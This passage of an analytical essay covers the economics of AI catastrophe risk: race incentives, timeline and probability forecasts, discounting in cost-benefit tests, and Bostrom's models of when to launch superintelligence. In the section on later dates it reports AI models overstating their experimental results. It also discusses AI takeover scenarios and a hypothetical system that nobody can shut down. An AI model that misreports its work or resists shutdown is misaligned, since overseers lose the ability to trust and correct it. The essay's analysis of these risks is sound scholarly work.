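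The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, cites Jones's result and describes humanity's survival as a global public good, which countries are tempted to let others pay for. Leigh sees a similar problem with companies, which profit from more capable AI while much of the benefit of their safety work goes to others.

Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but expects the others to race anyway and believes it would be safer than they are. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, with enough competitors, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Giving each firm more resources always brings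 that AI sooner, and can make disaster more or less likely depending on the number of firms. A subsidy that companies could use as they liked might therefore increase the risk. Jones has suggested taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

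## How soon and how likely: the forecasts behind the argument

Shulman and Thornley's test and Jones's model both need forecasts of when an AI catastrophe would happen and how likely it is, and one forecast can be right while the other is wrong. Someone who expects machines to surpass human intelligence by 2028, but agrees with Gans that they would leave us alone, has only a few years to discount over but also almost no risk to remove. Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, but not before 2100, believes the risk is enormous, but few people alive today will live to face it.

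### Forecasts of when

The shortest forecasts became even shorter in November 2026. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, had studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

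Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecasting methods give somewhat different dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from how much workers say AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from a single company, and outsiders can't check the most important parts. METR (2026) discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration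 at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a similar warning that month. He said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He spoke as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

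Larger panels expect later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI arrives, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction, is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

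The panel answered in April and May 2026, six months before METR's report. Some of the panel's short-term forecasts already looked slow. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The distance of these dates is also suspicious, because forecasters have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues with a median of 2047, which was then 24 years away. The new panel's median of 2050 is also 24 years away. But the median in a 2018 survey paper was 2061, so expectations did move closer between that survey and the 2023 one.

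The gap between 2027 and 2050 affects the cost-benefit test. The cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's programme breaks even if the deaths would come after about 17 years at the higher American discount rate of 7%, or 39 years at the lower rate of 3%. If the catastrophe came in 2050, the programme would therefore fail the test at 7% and pass at 3%. The test avoids the dispute over discounting if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, but may not if the panel's are.

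### Reasons to expect later dates

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a research project alone. They gave two leading models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published but the models had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance improve their scores, and then overstated their results. Two newer models also failed to match the human technique, though they had probably seen the paper describing it in training.

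Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their result is compatible with METR's. At Anthropic, AI works alongside human researchers who can catch its mistakes, so it could greatly speed up their work even if it can't replace them.

AI also does worse on real work than some benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's performance inside their companies. At 80% success, the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65% on average when tested on Epoch AI staff's own tasks. But these gaps can close quickly. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2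 Astra at real work?* reports that a newer Anthropic model averaged 82% a month later, though it still did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any of Epoch's own tasks.

Full automation of AI research would not itself be a catastrophe and would not necessarily lead to one. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept together: AI will soon improve itself, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then quickly transform the world. METR's evidence concerns the first claim. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that this evidence does not support the second, because progress outside AI research might depend on data that take a long time to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence moderately supports the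 second claim, because a larger speed-up than expected suggests that the process of AI improving AI could keep accelerating.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a broader case for slow change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades as people and institutions adapt. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's data, Narayanan predicted that people would still have essential, hard-to-specify work even after every well-defined task was automated, so there would be no sudden jump. He said software companies had already automated nearly all their coding with only a moderate increase in speed.

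This argument is strongest against forecasts of explosive economic growth. It is weaker against Christiano's fear that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could, without first spreading through the economy, become too capable for humans to control. Narayanan partly agrees. He thinks humans could lose control if AI came to improve itself with no people involved, and he would regulate that process directly.

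### Forecasts of how likely

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them gave the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. The higher figure shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers.

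The experts in the 2026 survey described above gave a higher figure, 17% under business as usual, but their figure covers any catastrophic outcome from AI misalignment.

Superforecasters are much less worried than AI experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, predicted long-term risks and tried to persuade one another. After months of debate, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

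According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025, so these results don't settle which group to trust. The experts may know more about AI, but they may also be more likely to have entered the field because it worried them. Superforecasters may be better at judging odds, though they developed that skill on questions about more ordinary events.

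These probabilities also need converting before we can use them in the cost-benefit test, which counts deaths. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people. If half of takeovers killed at least 5 billion people, his 10% would imply a 5% risk of a global catastrophe within one year. Shulman and Thornley assume a 1.85% risk over a decade from all causes.

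### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody has a sound way to estimate these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid from physics. There are no past cases of human extinction by AI, and no accepted theory for predicting it. Forecasts therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing that judgement as a number can make it look more precise than it is.

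The usual reply, from Shulman and Thornley, is that the risk only has to exceed some minimum. With their cautious values, and counting only Americans already alive, $10 billion for AI safety has to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 52,000, so the minimum risk depends on what share of it the money can remove. The table also shows a budget of $100 billion, which Jones suggested in 2025.

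| Share of the risk removed | Lowest risk over the decade that justifies $10 billion | Lowest risk over the decade that justifies $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10% | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 520 |
| 1% | 1 in 520 | 1 in 52 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 52 | 1 in 5 |

Spread evenly until 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 2,000 per decade. The $10 billion would have to remove about 4% of that risk, or about 0.5% of the risk that the AI experts see. Extinction would kill everyone, not just 5 billion people, which nearly halves both shares. Both groups could reasonably support the $10 billion budget. For $100 billion, the shares are 40% and 5%, so the decision could depend on which group's forecast is used. Jones's corrected model, which covers budgets of whole percentages of GDP, requires a risk of at least about 2% on most of his assumptions.

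The reply is therefore good for modest budgets but poor for very large ones. It also addresses only half the objection, because our estimates of how much spending reduces the risk are as unreliable as our estimates of the risk itself.

But a government that declines to estimate the risk and spends nothing has still made a choice. On these values, that choice is right only if no available $10 billion project would lower the risk by 1 in 52,000. Very small risks would not justify large spending, however. On the cautious values, eliminating a one-in-a-billion risk of a global catastrophe would be worth only about $500,000 to living Americans, whereas an argument that counted trillions of future people could justify spending vast sums on it.

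### When half of the risk comes later

Suppose mitigation would lower the risk that an AI catastrophe kills all Americans by 0.1 percentage points. Half of this reduction applies to a catastrophe 20 years from now, and half to one 60 years from now. Assume also that 80% of the 330 million Americans alive today will still be living in 20 years and 30% in 60, roughly in line with current death rates.

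The earlier half of the reduction would save 0.05% of 264 million people, or 132,000 lives in expectation, and the later half would save 0.05% of 99 million, or 49,500. At $10 million per life, the earlier half is worth $1.32 trillion and the later half $495 billion. Even without discounting, the later half is worth less than two-fifths as much to people alive today, because most of them will have died of other causes by then.

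| Discount rate | Value of removing the risk in 20 years | Value of removing the risk in 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,320 billion | $495 billion |
| 1.4% (Stern) | $1,000 billion | $215 billion |
| 3% | $731 billion | $84 billion |
| 7% | $341 billion | $9 billion |

If the whole reduction applied in 20 years, it would be worth about $2 trillion at Stern's rate. Moving half of it to year 60 lowers the total to $1.2 trillion. At 7%, the same change lowers the total from $682 billion to $350 billion, nearly all of which comes from the half that still applies in year 20.

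The choice of rate matters far more for the later risk. Raising the rate from 1.4% to 7% divides the value of removing the earlier risk by three and the value of removing the later risk by 25. A $100 billion project that reduced only the earlier risk would pass at every rate in the table. If it reduced only the later risk, it would pass at 1.4% and fail at 3%.

The table holds the VSL fixed, as Shulman and Thornley do. If the VSL instead rises with incomes enough to cancel the growth term, only δ remains in the discount rate, and the later half is worth $466 billion with δ at 0.1% or $151 billion with δ at 2%. A $200 billion project against the later risk would then pass a cost-benefit test at the lower δ and fail at the higher one. The people it saved would all be over 60, with perhaps half as many years left on average as those saved in year 20, so valuing years of life instead of lives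 would lower the later figures further.

The expert panel's figures give about a 40% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2065. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks AGI is the main source of danger should place much of the risk decades away.

### An early mistake with late deaths

AI could become dangerous decades before people die from it, so a forecast of the first date is not always a forecast of the second. Suppose that in 2028 a company releases an AI system that nobody can later shut down. It needs human workers at first, but over the following decades it takes more and more of the land and energy that people depend on, and in 2086 they die. Governments would have to act before 2028 to prevent these deaths, but the benefit belongs in the right-hand column of the table because the deaths are 60 years away.

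Forecasts of short timelines, like those of the AI Futures Project, therefore indicate how urgently governments need to act, but t in the cost-benefit formula is the time until people die. Christiano expects a takeover and the deaths to be close together in many cases, because he thinks people might die during the takeover, or shortly afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. If he is right, t is also short in those cases.

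Companies could make some mistakes before the dangerous system exists. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months. If an adversary stole the methods now, a company that later slowed down for safety could no longer prevent others from moving ahead.

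The time between human-level AI and superintelligence is also uncertain. In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The AI Futures Project now expects a much shorter gap, but an analyst who is unsure about its length should spread the deaths over a range of dates and discount each part separately.

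### What evidence can settle

Forecasters can check their predicted dates against events and find out if they were wrong. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI advances from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Forecasts that move this much in a year deserve wide margins of error.

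The probability of catastrophe is harder to test, because the event can't happen repeatedly. Researchers can still study the events that would have to come first, such as AI systems evading control, and whether a safety technique stops them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low. METR also thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

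No experiment of this kind could tell us whether δ should be 0.1% or 1.5%. Stern and Nordhaus could have agreed on every fact about the climate and still disagreed about δ. For a danger in the next decade or two, the outcome of the test depends much less on δ than on how large the risk is and how much of it mitigation can remove. Those are questions of fact, but the answers may come late. By the end of 2027 we will know whether AI can replace the best human researchers. If it can, a government that waited to find out will have missed the year in which Christiano and the AI Futures Project most wanted it to act.

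## When mitigation means delay, the discount rate matters again

The mitigation in the calculations so far costs only money. If a government pays for safety research or a network to detect new pathogens, taxpayers have less to spend on other things, but AI can develop as fast as before. Other measures lower the risk by making AI arrive later. A government might pause the training of more powerful systems, or forbid companies to release them until they pass safety tests. Some measures both fund mitigation and slow AI down. The tax on AI chips that Jones has suggested would raise money for safety research, but it would also make AI more expensive to develop.

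Mitigation that delays AI also delays its benefits. If a pause pushes an AI-discovered cure for cancer from 2035 to 2040, people who die of cancer in between lose the years the cure would have given them. Many of them are alive today, so a calculation limited to present people must weigh their losses against the deaths a pause might prevent. They could lose decades or even centuries of life, which is long enough for δ to matter. A pause would also delay any growth that AI brings, and the value of that growth depends on η.

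### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones studied this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) before he studied safety spending. The paper is about how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The figures here come from the working-paper version (Jones, 2023).

In the simpler of his two models, consumption grows by 10% a year while people use advanced AI, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. People choose how many years to use it, and afterwards their consumption stays at the level it has reached. Growth and danger both take effect at once in this model, so a higher δ shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion and drops out. People should keep using AI until

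value of a year of life = g / h

where g is the growth rate with AI, h is the yearly risk of extinction, and the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for Americans today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000.

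How fast a year of life gains value as people grow richer depends on η. If η is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before that value goes from six to ten, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If η is 2, a 57% rise is enough, so people should stop using AI after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g / h falls from ten to five. The value of a year of life is already six, so people should not use AI at all, whichever value of η is right.

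In the second model, people decide once whether to switch on AI. Doing so permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, or makes consumption infinite at once, but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. He also considers AI that improves medicine enough to cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

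| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth almost any gamble when η is close to 1. But when η is above 1, welfare has an upper limit that no amount of consumption can exceed. On Jones's figures for η = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of that maximum. Ordinary growth would close much of the remaining gap anyway, so AI could add little.

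Longer lives are worth much more because they do not run into this limit. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, except that it comes later. With a discount rate of 1% and a death rate of 1%, a person's future is worth 1 / 0.02, or 50 years of life today. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1 / 0.015, or about 67 years. To get the second future instead of the first, a person should accept up to a 25% chance of dying immediately, even if AI does not make them any richer. This accounts for most of the figures in the lower rows.

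In this model δ matters, and the direction of its effect depends on what AI provides. Jones's calculation includes people not yet born, but δ and the birth rate affect his results only through the gap between them. His table therefore also applies if we count only present people and set δ at 1%. We used his equation, with η at 2 and growth at 10%, to find the tolerable risk for present people at other values of δ.

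| δ | AI only makes people richer | AI also doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3% | 5.7% | 17.8% |

If AI only makes people richer, patient people should be slightly more cautious, because they care more about later decades, when they would be fairly rich even without AI and would still lose everything in a catastrophe. They should accept much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because the extra years come at the end and a patient person gives them nearly full weight. Jones finds that the discount rate matters even more when he includes later generations. With infinite consumption and η at 2, a low enough discount rate cuts the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI doubles them.

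### Ordinary growth and a six-month pause

Jones's simpler model makes AI look better than it should, because it assumes no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) instead assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year whenever people are not using AI. With η close to 1, this change cuts the optimal length of time to use AI from 37 years to 15. With η at 2, people should not use it at all.

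This change also makes the simpler model depend on δ again. The 15 years is for a δ of 5%. Keeping everything else the same, we calculate about nine years at 2% and none at 1%. More patient people give more weight to the wealth that ordinary growth will bring them later, so they are less willing to risk it.

Houlden then asked whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile. He assumed that AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk, and that safety work during the pause would lower this risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only when η was close to 1 and either δ was low or the pause achieved the larger risk reduction. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. With a higher η, people would stop using AI after a few years, so they would gain less from making each year safer.

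Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in that part of his code. In the corrected version, pausing can be worthwhile in cases where it was not in the original. In both versions, he assumed how much safer a pause would make AI rather than estimating it. He also points out that a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to achieve that improvement.

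### Launch now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned about the dangers of AI, and his earlier work helped establish longtermism. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets future generations aside and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them, including ageing.

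He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

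(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%.

This calculation gives a year of life in the thirty-first century the same weight as next year. To add discounting, let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. Someone whose yearly risk of death is always m can expect 1/m more years. If they also discount those years at δ, their future is worth 1 / (m + δ) years of life today. Launching is then the better choice when

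(1 − p) / (m₁ + δ) > 1 / (m₀ + δ)

and rearranging this gives the highest acceptable risk:

p < 1 − (m₁ + δ) / (m₀ + δ)

With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, we calculate these values from Bostrom's model.

| δ | Value of life without superintelligence | Value of life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 583 years | 93% |
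| 1.5% | 25 years | 64 years | 61% |
| 3% | 18 years | 33 years | 44% |

At a δ of 3%, most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing, so a successful launch less than doubles the value of a person's future. At Stern's 0.1%, a successful launch multiplies that value by about fifteen.

A near-zero δ favoured strong climate action because the distant benefits came from being careful. With AI, they come from going ahead, so the same δ favours accepting the risk. Someone with Stern's δ who counts only present people should accept a risk of extinction twice as high as someone with a δ of 3% should. The discount rate matters even when the catastrophe is a year away, because the benefits of avoiding delay can last for centuries.

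### How long to wait

Few people propose giving up superintelligence for ever. Most who want delay hope to use the time to make it safer, and Bostrom's next model allows for this. Suppose safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate λ. In each further year of waiting, people become less likely to die in the launch, and they also have a year of ordinary life. In exchange, some of them die before the launch, and the rest have to wait longer for its benefits. They should launch when these gains and losses balance, which happens after

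t = (1/λ) × ln[p₀(m₀ + δ + λ) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, where p₀ is the risk of launching today. If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch at once.

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (λ of about 0.105). If the risk starts at 20%, we calculate from his model that the best wait is 0.7 years with δ at zero and 2.6 years with δ at 3%. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years with δ at zero and 11.3 years with δ at 3%. Raising δ from zero to 3% more than halves the acceptable risk when the choice is between now and never, but here it adds only about two years to the wait. From either starting risk, people wait until the risk has fallen to 19% with δ at zero or 15% with δ at 3%, and safety work lowers the risk from 19% to 15% in about two years.

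When safety improves slowly, δ matters far more. The table gives the best wait for an initial risk of 50%. We calculated the column for δ = 0, and the others come from the appendix to the online forum version of Bostrom's paper.

| Share of the risk removed each year | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
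| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |

In the top row, people with δ at zero should launch immediately despite a 50% chance of extinction, while those with δ at 5% should wait so long that three-quarters of people alive today would die first. The difference almost disappears in the bottom row, where safety work makes a launch fairly safe within four years. Whether the dispute over δ matters for a pause therefore depends largely on the factual question of how quickly researchers can make AI safer.

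In the same model, suppose a launch today carries a 5% risk. A one-year delay is then worthwhile for present people only if it lowers that risk by about 2.3 percentage points with δ at zero, or 2.2 points with δ at 3%. To pass Shulman and Thornley's test, $10 billion of safety spending had to lower the risk of catastrophe by only 1 in 52,000, or about 0.002 points. If Bostrom is right about how much AI would improve people's health, a year's delay therefore has to lower risk by more than a thousand times as much.

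### When impatience favours going sooner

So far we have assumed that a year of life after the launch is no better than a year of life now. If it is much better, the effect of δ on the best wait can reverse. The table shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of it each year.

| δ | Life after AI is equally good | Life after AI is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
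| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

An impatient person cares most about the next few years. If superintelligence would make little difference to how good those years are, it makes sense to enjoy them and put off the danger. But if it would make them twice as good, waiting means missing that improvement in the years the person values most.

At this rate of safety progress, we calculate that the reversal happens once life after AI is about 1.23 times as good as life now. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, life after AI has to be about 3.4 times as good. The reversal applies only to the best time to launch. In the choice between launching now and never launching, a higher δ always lowers the acceptable risk, because the years lost by never launching are mainly distant ones.

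How much better life could become depends partly on η. With η at 2, Jones's model implies that even infinite consumption would make life only 7/6, or about 1.17, times as good as an average American's life today, too little for the reversal. With η at 1, a 55-fold rise in consumption would make it 1.67 times as good, which is more than enough. Bostrom doesn't derive his doubling from income, and better health or companionship might improve lives in ways that money can't. But an analyst who expects the improvement to come mostly from wealth has to choose η before knowing even the direction of δ's effect.

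Bostrom also considers that people may value extra years less when they already expect many. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Using a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, he finds that the 6.7-year wait in the table lengthens to 8.4 years. The change is modest, but such estimates come from questions about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has experience choosing between 40 years and 1,400.

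### A pause at the last stage

Safety work probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess what later ones will be like. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore divides the time after AGI becomes possible into four stages, in which safety improves very quickly for weeks or months, quickly for about a year, more slowly for several years, and very slowly after that.

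With progress of this kind, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years between building AGI and releasing it widely. With longer pauses, the deaths and postponed benefits usually outweigh the added safety. In many of his scenarios it is also best to reach AGI sooner than companies otherwise would, a combination he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The reason is that a year of waiting does about the same harm at any stage but improves safety much more once AGI has been built.

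This advice assumes that a developer can pause after building AGI, before fully deploying it. If companies or countries are racing, the first to build AGI may have only a few months' lead, and Bostrom acknowledges that this limits how long a single company could pause. If the pause is that short, reaching AGI sooner would leave less total time for safety work. The plan also depends on developers noticing when a pause becomes valuable, before the system can resist them.

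In another version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, but researchers can test it. Safer systems are more likely to pass, so the best plan is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. This plan does better than any fixed launch date, as long as the people in charge act on the results.

Bostrom considers what would happen if other medical advances had lowered the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year by the time AGI was possible. Few people would then die during a delay, and the best length of delay would depend largely on the discount rate, δ. At a δ of 3%, the best pauses become only somewhat longer, since people still want the better life that AI would bring. At 1.5%, they become much longer if the risk is still high.

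He does not treat any of this as a policy recommendation. Nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause might move development into secret military projects or to less careful countries. Computing power could build up during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. People who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future could keep postponing the launch while always planning to go ahead later. Discounting at a fixed δ does not cause this problem.

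### Who would get the 1,400 years?

The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted Bostrom's abstract in February 2026 without comment. The mathematician Olle Häggström and readers of the forum version offered detailed criticism.

Several readers questioned the 1,400-year figure because superintelligence might not be able to stop ageing, or the treatments might reach only some people. Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom agrees that a foreseeable breakthrough of this kind could justify waiting up to 50 years, but critics noted that he never estimates how likely one is.

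We can use his model to see how much this assumption matters. The table gives the highest acceptable risk when the choice is between now and never.

| What a successful launch brings | δ = 0.1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can expect to live another 1,400 years | 93% | 44% |
| One person in ten can, and the others gain nothing | 59% | 7% |
| Everyone can expect 60 more years instead of 40 | 32% | 15% |

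The middle row also applies if there is a one in ten chance that the treatments work for everybody. With a δ of 3%, this uncertainty removes most of the case for taking a large risk, but with 0.1%, even a small chance of such a long life can justify a gamble most people would think reckless. Nordhaus's worry about speculative forecasts therefore applies even to forecasts about people already born.

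The averages also hide a conflict between old and young. Using Bostrom's formula with δ at 3%, an initial risk of 50% and safety work that removes 10% of it each year, we find that someone with 9 years left should want to delay the launch by about 1 year, and someone with 60 years left by about 15. The first person will probably die during a long pause, while the second has time to wait for a safer launch.

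Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the badly off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He rejects the opposite view, that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, which would give more weight to the young and support longer waits. He does so partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over eighty would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

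### Consent and what people care about

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but suggests that developers should at least need the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

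He also doubts that people have the preferences built into the model. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to a thousand, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. He offers no survey, but the objection fits ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is based on what people would pay. Bostrom instead calculates what would maximise their expected years of life and assumes that they should want it. However, the VSL cannot settle the matter, because risks of 20% or 50% are far too large for it to apply.

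Another forum reader considered the choice between launching now and never launching, and compared a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone to one that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, yet almost everyone would call the second a crime. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen at random may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he notes that many people think extinction is worse.

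A reader of the forum version objected more broadly that counting only years of good life leaves out much of what people care about, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world. Bostrom does consider that a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

That reply works for relatives who are alive now, but not for the wish that the world should go on, because no opposite wish offsets it. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's calculation leaves this preference out. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the view the paper examines as a complete account of what matters. So even an analysis limited to people alive today needs some way to value what happens after they die, if it goes by what those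 people want.

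## What concern for future generations adds, and which case to put to governments

Cost-benefit analysis can value what happens after people die, because it counts whatever they would pay for, and some would pay for humanity to outlive them. Shulman and Thornley leave this wish out of their main calculation and add it separately. Without it, a calculation that counts only people alive today gives little weight to several things that could matter greatly to later generations.

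### What a count of deaths leaves out

Suppose, for example, that the United States built a refuge, a large shelter with enough people and equipment to survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation afterwards, for 10,000 people who would otherwise die. If the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade is 1.85%, the refuge would save 185 lives in expectation, worth about $660 million on Shulman and Thornley's cautious values. But the main reason to build it is that the survivors could have descendants, and the $660 million doesn't include any value for those descendants.

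Someone who counts deaths will also give nuclear war a higher priority than someone who cares mainly about the distant future. Toby Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century and a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, but he puts the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%.

For AI, the most serious harm left out may be a permanent takeover that kills few people. Living people would still lose something, and could in principle put a price on it. If Americans thought living under permanent AI control would be a fifth as bad as dying, then on the same cautious values, lowering the risk of it by 0.1 percentage points ten years from now would be worth about $235 billion to them.

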